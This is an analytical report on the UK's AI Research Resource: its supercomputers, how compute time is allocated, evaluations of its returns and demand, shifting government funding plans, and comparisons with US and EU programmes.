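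Safety researchers can apply, but mostly under other headings. Gateway's suggested topics include algorithms that resist adversarial attacks (inputs designed to make a model fail) and algorithms that can explain their decisions. The bigger calls don't list safety among their priorities. In June 2025, the UK government invited researchers to use Isambard-AI for fundamental AI research, biosciences, materials, and defence and national security. The two AI for Science calls concentrated on fields such as fusion and medicine. Both also had a category for AI-driven discovery, which in 2026 covered new algorithms and software tools. A safety team could have made a case there, but it would have competed on scientific discovery with researchers who specialise in it.

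Some of this work has gone ahead. The University of Bristol mentions a project on Isambard-AI about how to train AI agents to be secure and how easily someone can corrupt them. UKRI does not treat safety as a category in these calls, so it is hard to say how much compute outside safety researchers have had in total.

They may also come to rely less on the state. *Nvidia’s $250m UK AI bet sparks warning over 'foreign dependence'* (Koopman, 2026) reported in October 2026 that Nvidia was putting $250 million into British AI safety research. That is roughly £190 million for safety research alone, well over half the budget for the first phase of AIRR. But Nvidia already supplies most of AIRR's chips.

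### What people have run

Fusion was the most prominent use that Dawn's partners announced. Researchers from UKAEA and Argonne ran a scaling test on Dawn, which is typical of the first work on a new supercomputer. Ideally, twice as many GPUs would finish the same simulation in half the time. In practice, as GPUs are added, each has less to calculate and spends more of its time waiting for results from the others, until adding more hardly helps.

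UKAEA learns from such a test how many GPUs are worth requesting and whether its code is ready for the much larger Aurora, but the test reveals nothing new about plasma. The study is evidence that serious fusion code ran on Dawn, but Calleja gave no timings to show how well it ran.

According to the University of Bristol, researchers funded by the British Heart Foundation are modelling proteins on Isambard-AI to look for treatments for cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle. Another group is training language models that include Welsh, Gaelic and Cornish. Others are checking whether apps that detect skin cancer work less well on some skin tones, mapping pollution across the UK to the square metre, and tracking cattle for signs of illness.

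These projects suggest that AIRR has reached well beyond computer science departments, which was part of the case for it. But the university, which has an interest in promoting the machine, describes each project in a single line as work under way. Its list doesn't include results, such as whether the skin cancer team found any bias or whether the heart researchers have a candidate drug.

### The first official evaluation

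In November 2026, BIST published an evaluation of AIRR by the consultancy London Economics. It covers how the government set up the programme and how the first phase ran, drawing partly on a survey of users. Salmon, reporting for the UK research news service Research Agenda, summarises the verdict as a clear success.

London Economics called the speed of the set-up "remarkable", which is fair by the usual standard. The University of Bristol says a machine like Isambard-AI normally takes three to five years from funding to deployment, and Isambard-AI took under two. Ministers missed most of the dates they had set themselves, though.

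Universities were the heaviest users, with 414 projects at 43 institutions, an average of nearly ten each. That is less than half of the roughly 900 projects Alam counted by February 2026. Company projects may account for much of the difference, but the two counts may also cover different periods.

In the survey, the vast majority of users said that AIRR's benefits outweighed the time and resources it took to get access. About two-fifths said it had led to new innovations, products or services. Salmon does not say how many people answered. If 50 did, chance alone could move the two-fifths figure by about 14 percentage points either way.

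The survey has other problems that a larger sample would not fix. It covered only people who had won an award, leaving out those whom UKRI turned down or who gave up on Dawn because their code needed Nvidia's chips, and who might have said that access was not worth the trouble. Respondents may also want more computing time later from the officials who commissioned the survey, which could encourage them to report good results. The category "innovations, products or services" is broad enough that a new piece of research software could count as much as a medical device. Users who reported an innovation may well have managed it anyway on a university cluster or a rented cloud.

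The survey is still decent evidence that people who got onto AIRR found it useful. If users had simply wanted to please, more than two-fifths would probably have claimed an innovation. Many awards last only three months, so it would be odd if most had already led to something new. But the survey can't show how much of the work would not have happened without AIRR, which a government would want to know when deciding whether to buy more machines.

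UKRI's allocation method, perhaps unintentionally, makes it possible to measure the effect of access. UKRI partly draws lots among applications of similar quality, so the winners and losers in a tier should differ only by luck. An evaluator could follow both groups for two or three years and compare their papers, software and products. Some losers would get time in a later round, which would blur the comparison, but it would still be much stronger evidence than the winners' own accounts.

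London Economics found that AIRR had met its users' demand during the period it studied, but warned that demand was "starting to already appear constrained by system capacity", mainly because of the time going to the Sovereign AI fund's start-ups. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports over 200 applications in three months, for more than 67 million GPU hours. Isambard-AI and Zenith could supply about 53 million in a year if they did nothing else. Because the compute is free, applicants have good reason to ask for more than they need, so real need was surely lower. The fund responded in June 2026 by doubling the AIRR time available to its start-ups.

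## Is the AI Research Resource large enough, and how has government policy changed?

AIRR is large enough for most academic projects but far too small to train models like the ones that leading companies sell. In 2024 the government shelved the money for an expansion, and in 2025 it promised to make AIRR twenty times larger by 2030. By late 2026 the only new machine was Zenith.

### The £1.3 billion that Labour shelved

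In August 2024, a month after winning the general election, the Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of computing plans inherited from the Conservatives. The plans included £800 million for an exascale machine at the University of Edinburgh and £500 million for expanding AIRR. The 2023 Budget's figure of about £900 million probably also included AIRR's first £100 million. Dawn and Isambard-AI went ahead because their money came from the £300 million that ministers had already committed.

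The government's reason was that its predecessor had left billions of pounds of unfunded commitments. The Conservatives disputed this, and Salmon describes "protracted arguments" between the two sides over whether Edinburgh's funding had ever existed. Both sides may have been describing the same facts, because a chancellor can announce a project years before the Treasury gives any department a budget for it. Departmental budgets at the time ran only to March 2025, and most of the cost of a machine that size would have fallen after that.

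Science funding as a whole was growing. In November 2024 Peter Kyle told peers that DSIT's research budget would rise by 8.5% in real terms, according to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2024). So the government could have kept the AIRR expansion by giving it higher priority, as it did within a year.

### Three plans in eighteen months

The AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the investor Matt Clifford wrote for the UK government and which was published in January 2025, called for AIRR to grow at least twentyfold by 2030. Ministers accepted this but did not yet set a budget. *Compute infrastructure and the AI Opportunities Action Plan*, by the trade body techUK, described the plan as "more reserved" about publicly owned compute than earlier policy. A year later, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan One Year On* declared 38 of the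 plan's 50 actions met, but AIRR still consisted of the same two machines.

In the Compute Roadmap of July 2025, DSIT promised over £1 billion for AIRR and, separately, up to £750 million for a new Edinburgh supercomputer. AIRR was therefore promised about twice what Labour had shelved, but over a longer period. DSIT planned to spend roughly £250 million in a first stage and £750 million from 2027, with annual investment passing £300 million only in 2029. It also wanted to rent cloud compute and to bring in private partners to design, build and perhaps run new machines. techUK welcomed the direction but complained that the roadmap lacked detail.

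Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor as technology secretary, announced the AI Hardware Plan in June 2026. Its largest item is £750 million for a national AI supercomputer, due in 2030, which will join AIRR. This is probably the same money that DSIT had set aside for AIRR from 2027, since the sums are identical, although the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* calls it new.

Of that £750 million, £400 million will go on next-generation chips. The government planned to commit £150 million of this in summer 2026 to chips for inference (running a finished model). It would do so through an advance market commitment, a binding promise to buy a product that is not yet on sale if it meets an agreed specification. The remaining £250 million is for specialised chips as they mature. That leaves £350 million of the total for conventional processors and the rest of the machine.

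This is industrial policy as much as research policy, because British chip designers need a first large customer and the government is offering to be one. AIRR's users may get very efficient hardware, but they would also have to adapt their code to chips with a shorter track record than Intel's had.

| Plan | Promise | Money | In place by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action Plan (January 2025) | AIRR at least 20 times larger by 2030 | None specified for AIRR | Isambard-AI fully open, Zenith added |
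| Compute Roadmap (July 2025) | 420 "AI exaflops" by 2030; Edinburgh machine in early 2027 | Over £1 billion for AIRR, up to £750 million for Edinburgh | Zenith (£36 million), the AIRR Portal, a small cloud pilot |
| AI Hardware Plan (June 2026) | National AI supercomputer in 2030 | £750 million, probably from the roadmap's £1 billion | No machine yet |

The Edinburgh supercomputer is already behind schedule. DSIT had expected it to be running in early 2027, but by June 2026 the government had not yet launched the tender. Even Isambard-AI took nearly two years to deliver.

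### Twenty times what?

DSIT aims to expand the AI Research Resource from 21 "AI exaflops" in 2025 to 420 in 2030. DSIT did not state the numerical precision, but the 2025 figure matches the one Computer Weekly reported for Isambard-AI's second phase. That figure is the speed of 8-bit calculations with a shortcut that skips zeros, which most training runs don't use.

Isambard-AI accounts for the whole baseline, so DSIT seems to have left Dawn out of it. At ordinary 16-bit precision, the target would be equivalent to a rise from 5.4 to about 105 exaflops.

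Zenith adds nearly 6 AI exaflops on the same generous basis, bringing AIRR's total to about 27 AI exaflops, or 1.3 times the baseline. If the deadline means the start of 2030, a little over three years remain.

DSIT's £1 billion budget can buy the remaining 399 AI exaflops only if the price falls to around £2.5 million each. Isambard-AI cost £225 million, or nearly £11 million per AI exaflop, and at that price the remainder would cost over £4 billion. Zenith cost £36 million, or roughly £6 million per AI exaflop, although the £36 million may not include every cost. Chips have been improving quickly, so another halving or so by 2029 is quite possible. Waiting makes the target affordable, but it also means that researchers will spend most of the decade with something close to the present machines.

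Electricity is a smaller obstacle to the expansion than the power use of current machines suggests. Sunrise, Zenith's twin, draws 1.4 megawatts, and at that rate the extra capacity would need almost 100 megawatts. Isambard-AI's facility has 5 megawatts. *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?* (Olson, 2026) reports that Isambard-AI's creators want to build a much bigger successor in the field opposite and have secured access to ten times as much power. Those 50 megawatts might be enough for most of the expansion if the next generation of chips is twice as efficient.

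The choice of unit could matter more. Unless DSIT specifies the numerical precision, it could meet its target of 420 on paper with inference chips that add little to what researchers can train. DSIT also promised in the roadmap a library of real research programs for testing new machines, so that purchases would not depend on "theoretical metrics". A twentyfold gain on those programs would be a better target.

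### Too small for what?

Isambard-AI and Zenith together have about 6,000 GPUs. Olson points out that Anthropic has an agreement to use a SpaceX data centre in Tennessee with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, nearly 40 times as many. Even the 2030 target, equivalent to about 106,000 of Isambard-AI's chips, would be less than half the size of that data centre.

DSIT expected demand for compute at the frontier of AI to grow 10,000-fold by the end of the decade. If AIRR grows twentyfold over the same period, the ratio of that demand to AIRR's capacity will grow 500-fold.

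Several critics think Britain is falling short. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* (2025) predicts that by 2030 only a handful of countries will be able to obtain the capital, compute and power needed to lead in AI. Sherman (2026), in *The UK's AI strategy is missing one crucial piece*, argues that partnerships with foreign AI companies are no substitute for compute under British control. Shapps and Marks (2026), in *Britain has AI talent, but what about the compute?*, argue that British firms can't lead without better access to computing power. Grant Shapps sat in the cabinet that promised AIRR the £500 million that Labour later shelved.

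The critics are right that AIRR is too small for training the largest AI models. Meta reported using about 31 million GPU hours, on chips very like Isambard-AI's, to train the largest of its Llama 3.1 language models in 2024. The same training would have taken the whole of Isambard-AI almost eight months. The largest award in AIRR's 2026 call, 1.4 million hours, would have been roughly enough to train the smallest model in that family. Companies have since done much larger training runs.

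Running a leading model to study it takes far fewer chips than training it. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at 8-bit precision, so it fits on a single Zenith server. Researchers can do a lot of work on a model's internal values with a few dozen GPUs. A bigger AIRR would help with experiments that retrain large open models many times, which can use thousands of GPUs, but it would not give researchers access to the companies' best models.

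Simon McIntosh-Smith, who directs the Bristol centre that runs Isambard-AI, is AIRR's clearest defender. "You can still build something that's good enough," he told Olson. Cosine, a start-up, is using Isambard-AI to train a language model that banks, phone companies and weapons manufacturers could run on their own servers. Olson thinks this kind of fallback is a more realistic aim for Britain than a rival to OpenAI. The need for a fallback is real, because in June 2026 the White House briefly barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models.

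Olson reports that about three-quarters of Isambard-AI's time goes to academic research and a quarter to companies. That leaves no obvious share for AISI, unless Bristol counts its work as research. The machine runs at over 90% of capacity, and some applicants have asked for ten times the time available. McIntosh-Smith does not want to ration it by price, because some socially valuable projects would then lose out. He and his colleagues are asking for a larger machine, so they plainly don't think the present one is big enough.

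DSIT's position is somewhere in between. It accepts that public machines will be only a small share of the UK's compute, and it favours "big bets over small wins" when awarding time. With a fixed number of GPUs, favouring large awards means fewer researchers get access. One 1.4-million-hour award uses as much time as 140 full Gateway awards.

Private data centres may not fill the gap soon. Nvidia and its partners planned to have 120,000 GPUs in the UK by the end of 2026 (ITPro, *UK to host largest European GPU cluster*), but the country's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until the 2030s for enough electricity (Euronews, *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s*, 2026). In November 2026 the Lords Science and Technology Committee opened an inquiry into whether Britain's main problem is too little hardware or poor access to existing hardware, and it will take written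 evidence until 15 January 2027 (Business Quarter, *Lords examine UK's AI computing capacity*, 2026).

### A demand estimate that does not add up

BIST published two further studies alongside its evaluation of AIRR in November 2026. In one, the consultancy Technopolis estimates that the UK now uses the equivalent of 33 to 40 billion Nvidia H100 GPU hours a year, and predicts that this will reach 1.1 trillion by 2031. According to Salmon's account of the study, national programmes meet about 15% of current demand.

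These numbers are very hard to believe. A year has 8,760 hours, so 33 to 40 billion GPU hours would require around 4 million H100s running constantly all year. That is over 30 times the 120,000 GPUs in Nvidia's plan, which ITPro said would comfortably be Europe's largest deployment. At Isambard-AI's rate of just under a kilowatt per chip, they would draw 3.5 to 4 gigawatts, whereas DSIT put the UK's suitable data centre capacity at about 2 gigawatts in July 2025.

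The 15% figure is even harder to explain, because it comes to 5 or 6 billion hours a year, about a hundred times what Isambard-AI and Zenith could supply together. The UK's other public machines don't come close to making up the difference.

Writing "billions" instead of "millions" by mistake would not explain it either, because total UK demand would then be 33 to 40 million hours, less than Isambard-AI alone can provide in a year. The figures more likely measure different things. The total may include British use of AI services that run in data centres abroad, while the 15% may describe how survey respondents get their compute. If so, multiplying the two gives a meaningless number.

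The survey asked organisations about their current and expected use (Technopolis and London Economics' *UK High-Performance Computing for AI*). Technopolis acknowledges that its way of inviting responses probably overrepresented people who already use national facilities, which would inflate the 15% figure. Respondents probably also overestimated their expected use where compute is free.

Technopolis's forecast amounts to demand doubling roughly every year until 2031. In July 2025 the UK government expected demand to grow only 5.7 times by 2035. The gap could be smaller than it seems if the government's figure refers to electricity or physical chips, because each new chip does the work of several H100s. Neither number is a sound basis for deciding how large a machine to build without knowing what it refers to.

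The study is more useful on who needs compute. Almost half of the users surveyed have local or private clusters, and companies rely heavily on commercial clouds. National facilities provide just under a third of academics' usage. Technopolis also searched five years of research publications and found the fastest growth in AI-related work in the arts and humanities, at over 200%. It concludes that future demand will be spread across many fields, which supports those who want AIRR to make many moderate awards. But growth from a tiny base is weak evidence of how many hours of computing a field needs, since a historian who uses a model to transcribe letters may need far less than a protein lab.

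### Six pounds back for every pound

The other study estimates that the UK's public investment in AI compute, which covers more than AIRR, returns £6 for every £1 spent. This is the central figure in a range. DSIT (2025) had hired London Economics to develop a framework for quantifying such benefits, under a £214,422.50 contract that ended in March 2026.

AIRR had then been fully open for only eight months, and new drugs and products take years to reach the market, so most of the return must be a forecast. London Economics' *The scientific and economic impacts of ARCHER2, the UK's national supercomputer* (2026) puts the return on that older, non-AI machine at £8.30 per £1 over five years of operation. This is higher than the figure for AIRR, but ARCHER2 also has a track record that can be measured.

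AIRR's return depends on how much of the work would have happened without it. Olson cites a May 2026 survey in which 87% of Isambard-AI's users said they could not have done their work without free access. If a calculation credited AIRR with all the benefits and found a £6 return, counting only 87% of them would reduce it to about £5.20. If the true share were half, the return would be £3.

Even a sound estimate of the average return would not show how much to spend next. Britain was badly short of GPUs when it got the first few thousand, and officials allocated them to the applicants they ranked highest. The next hundred thousand might return less per pound, or more if they allowed a kind of research that nobody in Britain can do now.

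The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, warns that some forms of public compute can end up "simply subsidising incumbent companies". Most of the money for AIRR's chips has gone to American firms. A British return of £6 would therefore have to come from what researchers do with the chips, at least until there are British chips to buy under the Hardware Plan.

### How the US and the EU do it

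The American counterpart is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation launched as a pilot in January 2024. Federal agencies contribute time on their supercomputers, and companies including Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic donate cloud credits, hardware time or access to models. NAIRR has no flagship machine of its own. Using contributed resources let it start quickly, but its capacity depends on what partners choose to give. A federal task force had proposed $2.6 billion over six years for a full version. In 2025 the foundation began looking for an organisation to run NAIRR beyond the pilot.

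The EU's AI Factories resemble AIRR more closely. They combine publicly funded supercomputers with training and technical help, mainly for start-ups and researchers. EuroHPC, a partnership of the EU and participating countries, had chosen 19 sites by October 2025. One uses JUPITER, a German exascale machine with about 24,000 chips of the same type as Isambard-AI's 5,448.

| | AIRR | NAIRR | AI Factories |
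|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | About 6,000 GPUs on two machines | A changing pool of donated and federal resources | 19 sites, including one with about 24,000 GPUs |
| Who has the machines | Two universities, with state funding | Agencies, universities and companies | EuroHPC and host countries |
| Who can apply | UK researchers, companies, charities and public bodies | Mainly US-based researchers and teachers | Start-ups, other firms and researchers in participating countries |
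| Funding | £300 million announced in 2023, over £1 billion more by 2030 | Agency budgets and company donations | EU and national money, about €10 billion for 2021–27 including other supercomputers |

The European Commission also wants to build "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each. One gigafactory would match or exceed the whole of AIRR planned for 2030, if both are built. The UK is a member of EuroHPC, and DSIT says British researchers and businesses already have access to some of its supercomputers and AI Factories. A team that needs more chips than are available in Bristol may get them sooner by applying to EuroHPC than by waiting for AIRR's planned expansion.
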